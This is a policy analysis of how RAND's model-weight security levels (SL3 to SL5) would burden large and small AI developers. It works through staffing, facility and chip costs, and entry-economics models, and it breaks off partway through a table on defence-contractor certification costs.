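RAND estimates that SL4, the level meant to stop the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups, requires a security team of about 100 people or more. At least ten need direct experience with state attackers, and a significant number must be able to find zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

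The 5 per cent rule from SL3 still applies at SL4. A laboratory with 2,000 employees already needs 100 security staff at SL3. At SL4 it would need more experienced people but, by RAND's figures, not a larger team. A startup with 150 employees would have to go from 24 security staff to 100, or two-thirds of its workforce. If a law copied these numbers, the staffing rule would be one of the clearest ways it favoured large developers. A regulator could avoid much of this effect by specifying what the team must be able to do rather than how large it must be.

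Renting cloud computing also becomes harder, because the weights must be kept in a physically separate setup whose outside connections pass through simple chips that cannot run arbitrary programs. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot offer this, although a more specialised service might. The popular software platforms for machine learning would probably fail a strict SL4 review because they depend on so much other code. Securing or replacing them would take what RAND calls a very significant effort, and a small developer could not scale that work down in proportion to its size.

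Vetting investors, another SL4 measure, could be especially difficult for startups. RAND includes it because an investor can press a company to weaken its security or share access. A large developer that funds its research from revenue can afford to turn away a questionable investor. A startup that needs several funding rounds before it earns anything has to vet more investors relative to its size, and may have to turn down money it badly needs.

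Some SL4 measures burden large developers more than small ones. RAND gives the example of hardware that limits the total data leaving a protected setup each year to 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, the limit is 50 gigabytes. If a token of text takes four bytes, the setup could send out 12.5 billion tokens a year, or nearly 70,000 answers a day at 500 tokens each. That could be plenty for a newcomer with a few business customers. A popular service would need either a looser limit or many separate setups, each with its own guards and hardware.

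RAND says setting the limit accurately needs more research. Its experts disagreed sharply about whether limiting outgoing data is a good idea. Some thought a developer could do it without much harm to legitimate use, and others thought it would do severe harm and still not work.

### SL5: buildings, chips and people planned years ahead

The 2026 draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the American government's general catalogue of security controls. For each control it covers, the draft reproduces the government's text and adds what AI developers would need to do beyond it. A company that already follows the catalogue, perhaps because it sells to the government, would pay only for the additions, while a newcomer would also pay for the underlying controls.

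The draft requires an isolated network, which contains "weight enclaves" for the systems that work directly on the weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot experiment freely there. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the isolated network, under looser rules.

The secure rooms have sound-insulated walls, floors and ceilings that form an unbroken barrier, and they can have windows only where a safety code requires them. Entrances have two sets of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Racks in the enclaves need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Each network connection between sites needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a hidden flaw.

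Only staff in the highest of the draft's five vetting grades may enter these rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. If a site needs people inside around the clock, the two-person rule requires 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs. Every employee, including those in the lowest grade, must complete a long disclosure form modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances.

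Many of these costs grow with the size of the developer, since a larger one has more rooms, racks, connections and employees. But even the smallest complete system needs all the parts, which is difficult for a newcomer.

Large developers would face some restrictions that small ones could avoid. Each weight enclave must fit within a single facility, and the draft does not allow direct network connections between enclaves, so staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues say that this may make training a model across several sites infeasible, but it would not affect a developer that trains in one building. RAND's own version of SL5 allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, regardless of how many people work there. That is 1 gigabyte per person for a team of 50, but only 25 megabytes for a team of 2,000.

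A developer cannot add much of this at short notice. As far as possible, builders need to include the shielding in a secure room's original design. Assembling a vetted workforce takes time because the developer must set up a vetting process, deal with employment law in each place where it hires, and then vet people. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough or whether the government would have to help.

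Chips may take the longest. Security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when a chip's final design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say that these features take years to develop and that a customer cannot influence a manufacturer's plans after tapeout. They find gaps even in recent products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the computer's main processor to protect data in memory, and commercial chipmakers do not plan for physical attacks.

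A startup buying a few thousand chips has little influence over their design. A large customer has more, and could ask for security features that suit its own systems. But when a manufacturer adds a feature to a chip it sells to everyone, the startup gets it too, without having to negotiate for it. Early work by incumbents on chip security could therefore lower the cost of entry, except where they design chips only for their own use.

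The group behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* makes a much rougher guess that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the one large dollar figure for this level. In it, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the American government and industry jointly build full-scale SL5 data centres, which he says would need "tens of billions in funding". The government would own them. Smaller pilot facilities that run models without training them would come first.

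This figure is a poor guide to what a law would cost any one developer. Nevo does not break it down, and it appears to cover whole AI data centres, which are extremely expensive even without special protection. He recommends a feasibility study of the construction requirements, so the figure came before any detailed design. Still, it suggests that most private companies, including some that now lead the field, could not build at SL5 on their own.

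### Lost research time

Security burdens AI companies mainly by slowing them down, according to Brundage in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, so direct spending may not be the largest burden. When fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to the work, and dividing staff into compartments that are not allowed to share information leaves fewer people looking at each problem.

Some of RAND's measures would take up developers' time. At SL3, at least two people must approve a change to sensitive code. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait, for example for 24 hours, so that several people have a chance to notice and block a malicious change. A large laboratory can find a second qualified reviewer fairly easily, but a team of 20 may have to stop work when one person is ill.

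Nobody seems to know how large the total slowdown would be. Brundage mentions 50 per cent, but only as an example of a loss that no company could accept, and he adds that most measures have a smaller effect. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI. She also considers government security clearances too slow for the industry, which relies heavily on foreign staff. These are informed opinions, but neither author measured output before and after a company tightened its security. Some measures even save time. Brundage's example is single sign-on, which lets staff log in once for many systems.

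The burden of a security rule depends largely on whether it protects only the weights or also the research methods behind them. The methods are harder to contain because, as a later RAND report points out, they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A developer can protect its weights mostly by restricting access to some very large files, but to protect its methods it has to restrict conversation. Brundage thinks protecting weights is achievable but suspects that protecting methods is too burdensome for a large share of a company's secrets. A law limited to weights would avoid much of the lost research time, and it would help universities most because they depend on open discussion.

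Security measures may also put a company at less of a competitive disadvantage when the law requires them than when the company adopts them alone. Brundage is concerned about a company that tightens its security while its rivals do not. A law would slow all the covered developers, but not their competitors abroad.

### An estimate built from the parts

One can turn RAND's SL3 and SL4 measures into a rough yearly budget for two imaginary developers. The entrant has 150 employees and one site. The incumbent has 3,000 employees and five sites. The sizes of the security teams come from RAND, but all the other figures are assumptions, and anyone with better ones can replace them:

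- A security specialist or engineer costs $0.3 million to $0.6 million a year, including overheads.
- The hardened software needs 5 to 15 engineers in addition to the security team at SL3, and 15 to 40 at SL4.
- Vetting and monitoring cost $1,000 to $3,000 per employee at SL3, and $3,000 to $10,000 at SL4.
- Guards, secure rooms and special hardware cost $1 million to $5 million per site at SL3, and $5 million to $25 million at SL4, with construction costs spread over the life of the building.
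- Outside testing costs each developer $1 million to $3 million at SL3, and $3 million to $10 million at SL4. This probably understates the incumbent's bill.

| $ million a year | Entrant, SL3 | Incumbent, SL3 | Entrant, SL4 | Incumbent, SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | 7–14 | 45–90 | 30–60 | 45–90 |
| Software and access controls | 1.5–9 | 1.5–9 | 4.5–24 | 4.5–24 |
| Vetting and monitoring | 0.2–0.5 | 3–9 | 0.5–1.5 | 9–30 |
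| Sites and hardware | 1–5 | 5–25 | 5–25 | 25–125 |
| Outside testing | 1–3 | 1–3 | 3–10 | 3–10 |
| **Total, rounded** | **11–32** | **56–136** | **43–121** | **87–279** |

The incumbent has 20 times as many employees as the entrant, but it pays four to five times as much at SL3 and only about twice as much at SL4. SL4 costs the entrant roughly $290,000 to $800,000 per employee each year, compared with $29,000 to $93,000 for the incumbent.

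The dollar amounts could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The pattern is more reliable, because it comes mostly from RAND's minimum team sizes and from the software work that both developers must do. But it depends on how strictly a regulator applies those minimums. If the entrant could meet SL4 with 40 security staff, its total would fall to between $25 million and $85 million.

Lost research time makes the burden less uneven. Suppose that two-thirds of each developer's employees do research, that each researcher costs $1 million a year including computing power, and that SL4 slows them by 5 to 20 per cent. The entrant then loses $5 million to $20 million a year and the incumbent $100 million to $400 million. Including these losses, the incumbent's total cost at SL4 is four to five times the entrant's. If Brundage is right that delay is the main burden, comparing security budgets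 alone overstates the disadvantage of being small.

But a dollar figure probably understates how much delay hurts an entrant. If work slows by 20 per cent, a two-year project takes two and a half years. A startup without revenue has to raise money to cover the extra six months, while an incumbent can cover them with revenue from its existing models.

### What developers would spend anyway

The cost of complying with a law is each developer's total minus what it would have spent without the law. Suppose the incumbent has already reached SL3 voluntarily, while the entrant would have employed five to ten security specialists and done little else on security. A law requiring SL3 then costs the incumbent almost nothing and the entrant $9 million to $26 million a year. A law requiring SL4 costs the incumbent $31 million to $143 million and the entrant $41 million to $115 million, not counting lost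 research time, so the two would face similar bills despite their difference in size.

It is uncertain how close real incumbents are to SL3. Thiergart informally estimated that most were just short of it, but her estimate is more than a year old and came from her own contacts with the companies. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it calls ASL-3 security measures under its own policy, though no law required them. These include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, much like the output limits in RAND's scheme, so a duty to use such limits would require little more of Anthropic.

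Public commitments were weaker. In the company policies Nevo examined, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found no commitment to concrete security measures in OpenAI's policy, even for models that would make biological or chemical attacks significantly more likely. Companies may do more than they promise, so these policies are poor evidence of actual spending, but they suggest that a binding SL3 rule in 2025 would have imposed real costs on some of the largest developers.

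Those costs will shrink if incumbents keep improving their security voluntarily, and the burden of the same rule would then fall increasingly on newcomers. A legislature that waits until the leading laboratories already meet a security standard before requiring it will face less resistance from them but give them a greater advantage over newcomers.

Even a developer that already complies would bear some burden, because it would have to document its measures and could no longer drop one that proved a nuisance. Entrants might buy more security than this example assumes if business customers insisted on it.

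### Whether larger developers need more protection

Defenders of security rules can reply that a fair comparison would put the two developers at different security levels, because a larger developer usually has more valuable models, attracts more capable attackers and so needs stronger protection. The SL5 draft describes attackers who can spend up to $1 billion on an operation, and they have little reason to spend that much on a model two years behind the best.

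Brundage thinks developers can make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. If that is the standard, a model that cost $50 million to train needs far less protection than one that cost $5 billion. The SL5 draft also applies its strictest measures only to models above a capability threshold that the developer sets. A law that worked this way would let a newcomer start with modest security and add more as its models improved.

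The reply works well for developers behind the frontier but fails for one that catches up, because a thief gets the same capabilities from a newcomer's model as from an equally good model at a large laboratory. The thief would probably prefer to steal the one with weaker defences. The newcomer would then need SL4 just as it became a serious competitor, possibly before it had earned anything from its model.

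Brundage's standard also assumes that the thief could train a model instead of stealing one. A state can weigh those two options, but a criminal group usually cannot train a frontier model at any price. Even a model that was fairly cheap to train may be worth stealing for such a group if it can help with serious attacks, so training cost is a poor measure of how much protection the public needs.

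Large developers have more to defend because they have more employees whom a spy could bribe, more buildings and more copies of the weights. The estimate above includes much of this difference, since it assumes the incumbent has five sites and a larger security team, and the entrant still pays several times as much per employee.

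## How a fixed security cost changes who can enter

Suppose a developer spends K dollars a year on AI, and a law makes it buy security that costs F + vK. F is the fixed part of the bill, such as a minimum security team. The rest grows with the developer, and v is its share of AI spending. Dividing the bill by K gives the burden:

burden = F/K + v

The burdens below use invented figures, with v at 2 per cent.

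| Yearly AI spending (K) | Burden if F is $20 million | Burden if F is $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2% | 4% |
| $3.3 billion | 3% | 8% |
| $333 million | 8% | 62% |
| $100 million | 22% | 202% |

If the fixed cost F is $200 million, the smallest developer's security bill is twice its total spending on AI. If F is $20 million, a developer that spends $333 million on AI has a security bill equal to 8 per cent of that spending, the same share as a developer ten times its size when F is $200 million. People who disagree about whether security rules shut out newcomers may simply be assuming different values of F.

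A developer enters only if the profit it expects before paying for security is larger than the cost of security. Let m be that profit per dollar of AI spending. The security cost per dollar is F/K + v, so m is larger only when K is larger than F/(m − v). If m is 15 per cent, the smallest viable developer spends about $154 million a year when F is $20 million, and about $1.5 billion when F is $200 million.

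A high v gives large developers no advantage, since everyone pays the same share, but it can still prevent entry. If v is larger than m, nobody enters at any size. Much of the research time lost to strict security would count towards v.

### Realistic values of F

The rough budget built from RAND's staffing figures covered two developers, one with 150 employees and one with 3,000. If the smaller spends $333 million a year on AI and the larger spends $10 billion, the midpoints of their security bills give estimates of the fixed cost, F, and the variable cost, v. At SL3, which guards against criminals and insiders, F is about $19 million and v is 0.8 per cent of AI spending. At SL4, which guards against state-sponsored groups, F is about $79 million and v is 1 per cent.

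The $20 million column therefore represents SL3 fairly well. The high end of the SL4 estimates puts F at only about $115 million, so an F of $200 million would mean a rule stricter than SL4 or one that regulators applied in a very expensive way. There is no usable estimate for SL5, but if F were $1 billion, a developer spending $3.3 billion a year would bear a burden of 32 per cent.

Real values of K are hard to find because AI companies rarely disclose what they spend. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose some of their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two companies' yearly spending on R&D computing power with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The table applies the SL3 and SL4 values of F and v to those amounts to calculate the burdens.

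| Developer | R&D computing in a year | Burden at SL3 | Burden at SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 1% | 3% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 10% | 38% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 14% | 57% |

These percentages are too high because K should also include salaries. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2024 that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model. If MiniMax's costs split the same way, its full K is about $200 million to $280 million, and SL4 would cost 30 to 40 per cent of that. The two Chinese companies publish most of their models, so they are only examples of company size here.

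SL3 looks affordable for developers of this size, although 10 per cent is not trivial. SL4 would probably be too expensive. If m is 15 per cent, the smallest viable developer spends about $130 million a year under an SL3 rule and about $560 million under an SL4 rule.

### How an incumbent can gain from a rule that costs it money

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a leading firm can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. They compared this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive a rival out and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to take a short-run loss. Its rivals cut their output, so it can charge more or sell more straight away, even if none of them leaves the market. It also doesn't need more money than they have. One of the paper's examples is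 a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

In their model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals follow it. Suppose a rule raises the rivals' cost of producing one more unit by c. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, the price rises by

c / (1 + d / ((1 − s) × r))

where s is the dominant firm's market share, d measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and r measures how strongly the rivals' output responds to the price. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

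Suppose the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, d is 1 and r is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the rivals' cost per unit then raises the price by $4, so the dominant firm gains as long as the rule costs it less than $4 per unit. If the dominant firm had 90 per cent of the market, the price would rise by only $1.50, because the rivals would supply too little for their costs to affect it much.

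This formula doesn't apply directly to weight security because it concerns the cost of each extra unit, while much of the cost of weight security is fixed. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, notes that most of the theory concentrates on costs that vary with output. A higher fixed cost doesn't make a rival that stays in the market produce less, so it helps the incumbent only if it makes a rival leave or keeps one from entering.

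Schmalensee's small model of entry can show when this happens. In the model, one incumbent faces newcomers who must each pay 0.05 to enter. The table shows the results when every firm, including the incumbent, must also pay a security cost.

| Security cost for each firm | Entrants | Price | Incumbent's profit after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.053 |
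| 0.03 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.081 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.061 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.180 |

A cost of 0.01 keeps nobody out, so the incumbent loses 0.01. At 0.03 one entrant gives up, and the incumbent earns more than it did without the rule, even though it pays the same cost as the remaining entrant. At 0.05 the incumbent is slightly worse off than without the rule, because it pays more than at 0.03 but faces the same competition. An incumbent that wanted to use security law against newcomers would have to guess the costs at which entrants give up, and if it guessed wrong it would pay the cost without gaining from it.

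Incumbents also gain less from keeping out an entrant when several of them already compete with each other, as they do in frontier AI. If five firms are already in this market and the rule keeps out a sixth, each firm's earnings before the security cost rise only from 0.020 to 0.028. With one incumbent and two entrants, keeping one entrant out raises the incumbent's earnings from 0.063 to 0.111.

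A security law could also raise some rivals' costs through wages. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an American case about an industry-wide wage contract. Large, mechanised firms could afford the higher wages more easily than small ones that relied more on labour. RAND's measures require scarce staff with hands-on experience of state attackers. If a law made every frontier developer hire them at once, their pay would rise, and startups where they made up a large part of the workforce would suffer most.

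Some evidence suggests that companies act on this logic. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger argue that large firms support strict rules when the rules reduce competition. In an article about the research, they describe using a machine learning program to sort more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the firm wanted stricter rules. The program was right 86 to 87 per cent of the time. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th, and the pattern was strongest in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs were mainly fixed. They give the example of Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, which backed a 2009 tobacco law that smaller makers opposed.

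The researchers also tested whether large firms support rules because they expect to shape them, or because supporting rules makes the firms look reliable. Neither explanation accounted for the pattern. Even with a difference of 12 percentage points, many large firms don't fit the pattern, and the difference can't show why any particular AI laboratory supports a security law.

Among firms of similar size, those with a lot of specialised equipment tended to oppose regulation because they would have to rebuild that equipment. Similarly, an AI developer that already owns data centres might have to add shielding to them, while a newcomer could plan its first one around the rule. The newcomer might therefore pay less for shielding.

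### Money an entrant cannot get back

The burden formula treats a dollar spent on wages the same as a dollar spent on a specialised building, but the building is a greater risk for a newcomer. As Pindyck (2005) explains in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, a firm that closes stops paying salaries, but it has usually paid for the building before it knows whether anyone will buy its product.

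In his example, a newcomer earns 11.1 in the first period and either 44.4 or nothing in the second, with equal chances, so it expects 33.3 in all. It can therefore afford up to 33.3 at the start, or 16.7 per period. If it can pay as it goes, it can afford 22.2 per period, a third more, because it will shut down and stop paying if the market collapses.

Waiting has value too. Suppose entry costs exactly 33.3 at the start, so the newcomer expects to break even. If it waits until the second period and enters only if the market turns out well, it has an even chance of making 11.1, worth 5.6 on average. Entering now gives up that 5.6, which raises the full cost of entry to 38.9. *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry* (Pindyck, 2009) extends the example to a market that lasts forever. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, if demand could either rise or fall by half, a sunk cost of $60 million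 deters entry as much as $100 million would if waiting had no value.

Demand for any one company's AI models is at least as uncertain as that, so the sunk part of F should get extra weight. A company couldn't count on recovering the money by selling its shielded data centre in an AI slump. Pindyck points out that a steel mill is worth little to other steel companies when the price of steel has fallen, and the data centre would be just as hard to sell.

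However, the security team accounts for most of the entrant's bill at SL3 and about half or more at SL4. This spending is not sunk, apart from hiring and vetting costs. For the same yearly cost, a rule that requires staff is therefore easier on entrants than one that requires buildings. SL5 relies heavily on buildings and hardware.

Uncertainty about the law gives newcomers another reason to wait. A startup that doesn't know whether Congress will require SL3 or SL4 might build the wrong facility. Pindyck also describes cases in which firms can learn from each other's experience, so each waits for another to go first and nobody invests. Something similar could happen with a security standard that no developer has yet met. A clear and stable rule might encourage more entry than a long debate that produces no rule.

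Sunk costs can occasionally help an entrant. Pindyck cites work by Cabral and Ross, who showed that a newcomer that has spent money it can't recover is committed to staying, so incumbents have less to gain from trying to drive it out with low prices.

Investors deal with uncertainty by funding companies in stages. Mirendil, a San Francisco laboratory, launched in June 2026 with $200 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, and raised another $1 billion five months later (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). By the rough estimates for a small entrant, one year of SL4 security would have taken 22 to 61 per cent of the first round but only 4 to 12 per cent of the second.

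Founders also give up a smaller share of their company to raise extra money when its valuation is higher. To raise another $100 million, they have to sell about 10 per cent of a company worth $1 billion, but only 2 per cent of one worth $5 billion, the valuation that press reports mentioned before Mirendil's second round. When a security requirement takes effect can therefore matter as much to a startup as how much it costs. If it takes effect before the startup has results to show, investors may fund fewer companies and prefer founders who are already famous.

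Some newcomers would still enter, but later. Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, thinks it is more useful to ask how fast entry erodes profits than whether profits are excessive at one moment. A rule that delays a competitor by a year gives incumbents another year of higher prices, even if it keeps no one out permanently.

### Compute, talent and capital

Security is one of several barriers to entering frontier AI, and far from the largest. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI concluded that if the trend continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, an amount only the best-funded organisations could pay.

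Growth since then looks a little slower. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts later estimates from Epoch's database, which are quite uncertain. They put the most expensive training run by July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023, or roughly a doubling each year.

The final training run is also a small part of what a developer has to pay for. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its $5 billion in 2024 on the runs that produced released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that it never released. The share spent on final runs was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. A newcomer that can pay for one large run may therefore still be far from able to compete, and comparing the cost of security with the cost of a single run exaggerates how much security adds to a developer's costs.

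Talent is expensive, but unlike a data centre or a secure building, it can move to a new employer. Researchers who resign take years of experience with them, and investors often follow. Mirendil's chief executive used to co-lead a team at Google DeepMind, and several of the best-funded newcomers have founders who came from the incumbents.

A startup with enough capital can hire researchers, rent chips and pay for security, so these costs are barriers only to startups that lack capital. If a startup can't afford the researchers and chips, a security rule makes no difference to whether it enters.

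Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, lists four things large technology companies can use to hold back competitors: computing resources, data, access to models, and distribution channels. He thinks control over these lets incumbents choose which companies succeed and which fail in the AI market. None of the four depends on a security law, so repealing such a law would leave them all in place.

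A security cost hurts a newcomer more than these other costs would at the same size, for two reasons. First, an extra $50 million spent on computing power gives the newcomer a better model, but the same money spent on guards and locks does not. Second, a security rule can make computing power harder to get. MiniMax, for example, rents all the computing power it uses for research and development, but RAND's measures rule out the cheapest cloud rental at SL3 and probably any standard cloud service at SL4. A newcomer that now rents would have to pay for dedicated machines or find a specialised provider, and the estimate of F above doesn't include that extra cost.

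Several of the largest cloud providers also develop AI models. If they were the only companies able to offer computing power at the required security level, they would gain more control over the first of Corrigan's four points.

Security rules that cover more than the weights could also hurt newcomers by making their research more expensive. Denain and Wu explain that a developer behind the frontier should be able to skip many costly experiments, because it can learn what works from publications, rumours and the behaviour of leading models. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and they consider three companies too few to settle it. If the idea is right, a law that made incumbents keep their research methods secret would force newcomers to repeat more of the experiments, so K would rise along with F. A law that protected only the weights would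 not have this effect.

A newcomer can also train on a leading model's answers (distillation). Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Weight security does not prevent distillation, which requires only a customer's access. Incumbents have good reason to dislike the practice, but measures against it should not be counted as part of the burden that weight security places on new entrants.

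### Who entered between 2023 and 2026

The record suggests that entry is difficult but still happens, so a security rule could keep out developers that would otherwise have entered.

The clearest case of a new entrant is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimated training computation above 10^26 operations, the threshold used in many frontier AI laws. xAI was about two years old and crossed that threshold before any of its older rivals, at least among models whose training computation Epoch could estimate. But Musk is one of the richest people in the world, and a security bill of $100 million a year would hardly have stopped him, so xAI's entry is weak evidence of what an ordinary startup could do.

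Developers in China have narrowed the gap with American developers while spending much less. Corrigan notes that DeepSeek released models that rivalled American ones and cost customers less. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent only 3 to 4 per cent as much on research computing as OpenAI had in 2024. They were still some way behind the frontier and could learn from the leaders' earlier work.

In the United States, investors funded at least two very large entries in 2026, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean started Discovery Loop after he left his post as Google's chief scientist in August. It raised $1.2 billion in its first round with a team of 43, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google's former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. A security team of 24, RAND's minimum for SL3, would be more than half the size of the company, but would cost perhaps $7 million to $14 million a year,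 around 1 per cent of what the company raised. A company like this could find it harder to recruit and manage the security staff than to pay them.

Mirendil's investors include Google and Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI developers use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop. These startups may become serious competitors, but they are not fully independent of the companies they would compete with, which makes them slightly weaker evidence of open competition.

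Arcee AI is at the other end. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reports that it built all its 2025 models for about $20 million, including salaries, when it had $30 million in the bank. The largest has 400 billion parameters (weights). A year of SL3 security, at $11 million to $32 million for a small entrant, could have cost more than the models did. Arcee publishes its weights, so it would not have needed to protect them, but a closed developer with the same budget could not have paid for both the models and the security. Arcee later raised at least $150 million, according to an unnamed source.

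The cost of training a useful model may also be falling. Mirendil (2026) says that one researcher, working with AI agents, trained a competitive coding model from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing power. This is the company's own claim, and a coding model is not a frontier model. If the claim is true, though, security will become a larger part of small developers' cost of entry, because the cost of a round-the-clock guard post doesn't fall with the cost of training. Whether a law would cover such developers depends on its threshold.

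### When a small extra cost matters

A newcomer with a fixed budget can cover security costs by spending less on computing power, and so enter with a weaker model. One way to measure the setback is the time the cost of leading models takes to grow by the factor by which security costs shrink the newcomer's computing budget. If the newcomer has $333 million a year for everything and the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, paying $11 million to $32 million for SL3 puts it two to six weeks further behind. Paying $43 million to $121 million for SL4 puts it two to six months further behind. In the hypothetical case where the fixed security cost F is $200 million, the delay is about 13 months.

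These delays measure spending rather than ability, and a clever team can make up for a smaller budget. But they give a rough idea of how much the security cost matters, since few customers would notice if a model were a month less advanced, while many would notice a year's difference.

The extra security cost changes little for a developer that expects to make far more than it needs to break even, or for one that would stay out anyway because no investor will fund its chips. These two groups probably include most of the organisations that people mention in this debate, from xAI to a typical software startup. A newcomer can also absorb the cost more easily if it is allowed to pay after it has revenue, or to stop paying if the project fails.

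The same security cost can keep out a developer whose investors are nearly indifferent about funding it, like the second newcomer in Schmalensee's model. Losing one competitor matters most when there are few others and when developers must pay the cost before their first sale.

Mid-sized developers seem to be at greatest risk. With m at 15 per cent, an SL3 rule excludes almost no developer that spends more than $130 million a year, but an SL4 rule excludes closed developers that spend up to about $560 million. Companies with budgets like those of MiniMax and Z.ai would fall in that range if they kept their weights secret, but Discovery Loop and Mirendil would not if they spend their money within a year or two. These results depend on m, which is a guess. AI investors often accept years of losses in the hope of an enormous return, and if m were 50 per cent, the smallest viable developer under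 SL4 would spend only about $160 million.

This supports a narrower claim than critics usually make. Requiring SL3 is unlikely to change who competes at the frontier, but an SL4 requirement could determine whether a few medium-sized developers can compete there. How much that matters for competition depends on whether the next important competitor is likely to start with $300 million or $1 billion.

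### What an entrant gains from security

Newcomers need to protect their own weights as well. A startup may have a single model and no other asset that investors value, while an incumbent that loses one model still has others, along with its customers and brand. Mistral, one of the two companies whose leaks RAND counted, was less than a year old when its model leaked in early 2024.

The losses that security prevents should be weighed against its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a startup would lose $400 million if someone stole its model, and that SL3 lowers the yearly chance of theft from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. The protection is then worth $20 million a year, close to what it costs.

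If security is worth the price to a startup, it should buy it without a law, so defenders of a mandatory rule have to explain why it might not. The startup may underestimate the danger, or put security off in a hurry to release a model. The rule would then protect it from its own mistake, though its founders might fairly answer that they know their business better than a regulator does.

Newcomers also benefit when incumbents protect their weights. If someone stole a leading model and gave it away, a startup selling a slightly weaker one would lose many of its customers. A security requirement that applied only to the largest developers would protect the startup from this loss without costing it anything.

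Security can also win customers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that doubts about AI's risks are a major reason large companies hesitate to adopt it, and that audits and certificates can reassure them. They describe a buyer who values a product at its expected benefit minus a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects to gain $1 million from a startup's model but deducts $600,000 because it can't judge the risks, so the model is worth $400,000 to the bank. A trusted certificate that halves the deduction would raise that value to $700,000.

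An established company can reassure customers without a certificate. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers have promised to cover a customer's losses without limit in order to keep their sales up. Such a promise means little from a startup that could not afford to keep it, so a certificate may be worth more to a startup than to an established company.

This argument is about AI risk in general, and customers probably worry more about their own data than about the developer's weights. Outside security reviews and careful login controls protect both. Shielding a server rack to stop radio signals from escaping does much less to reassure a customer such as a bank. The commercial benefit therefore probably comes mostly from the lower security levels, which also cost the least.

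A mandatory standard has mixed effects on this benefit. Buyers who can't inspect a newcomer's security may assume it is weak, and a legal minimum gives them a reason not to. But when every frontier developer must meet SL3, meeting it no longer sets a startup apart from the others.

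## What similar rules did to small firms and university laboratories

No government has yet enforced a security standard for model weights long enough to show how it affects competition, so this section looks at fields with more experience. American defence contractors must protect military information from some of the same attackers, and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens must guard material that a thief could use as a weapon. European privacy law is a more distant comparison, but economists have measured its effects on small companies in some detail.

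### Cybersecurity rules for defence contractors

The US Department of Defense requires its suppliers to protect sensitive but unclassified information on their own computers. Under a clause in its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), they had until the end of 2017 to adopt 110 security requirements. At first, contractors only had to declare that they complied. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of the information the clause covered, according to Mitch and colleagues' comparison of American security regimes.

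The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) then created a certification scheme with three levels. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves every year against basic safeguards. At Level 2, they must meet all 110 requirements, and many need an outside assessor to confirm this every three years. Level 3 adds defences against the most capable attackers. A second rule from the Department of Defense (2025) began putting these levels into contracts in November 2025.

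The department estimated the following costs per firm:

| Cost | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $6,000 | $4,000 |
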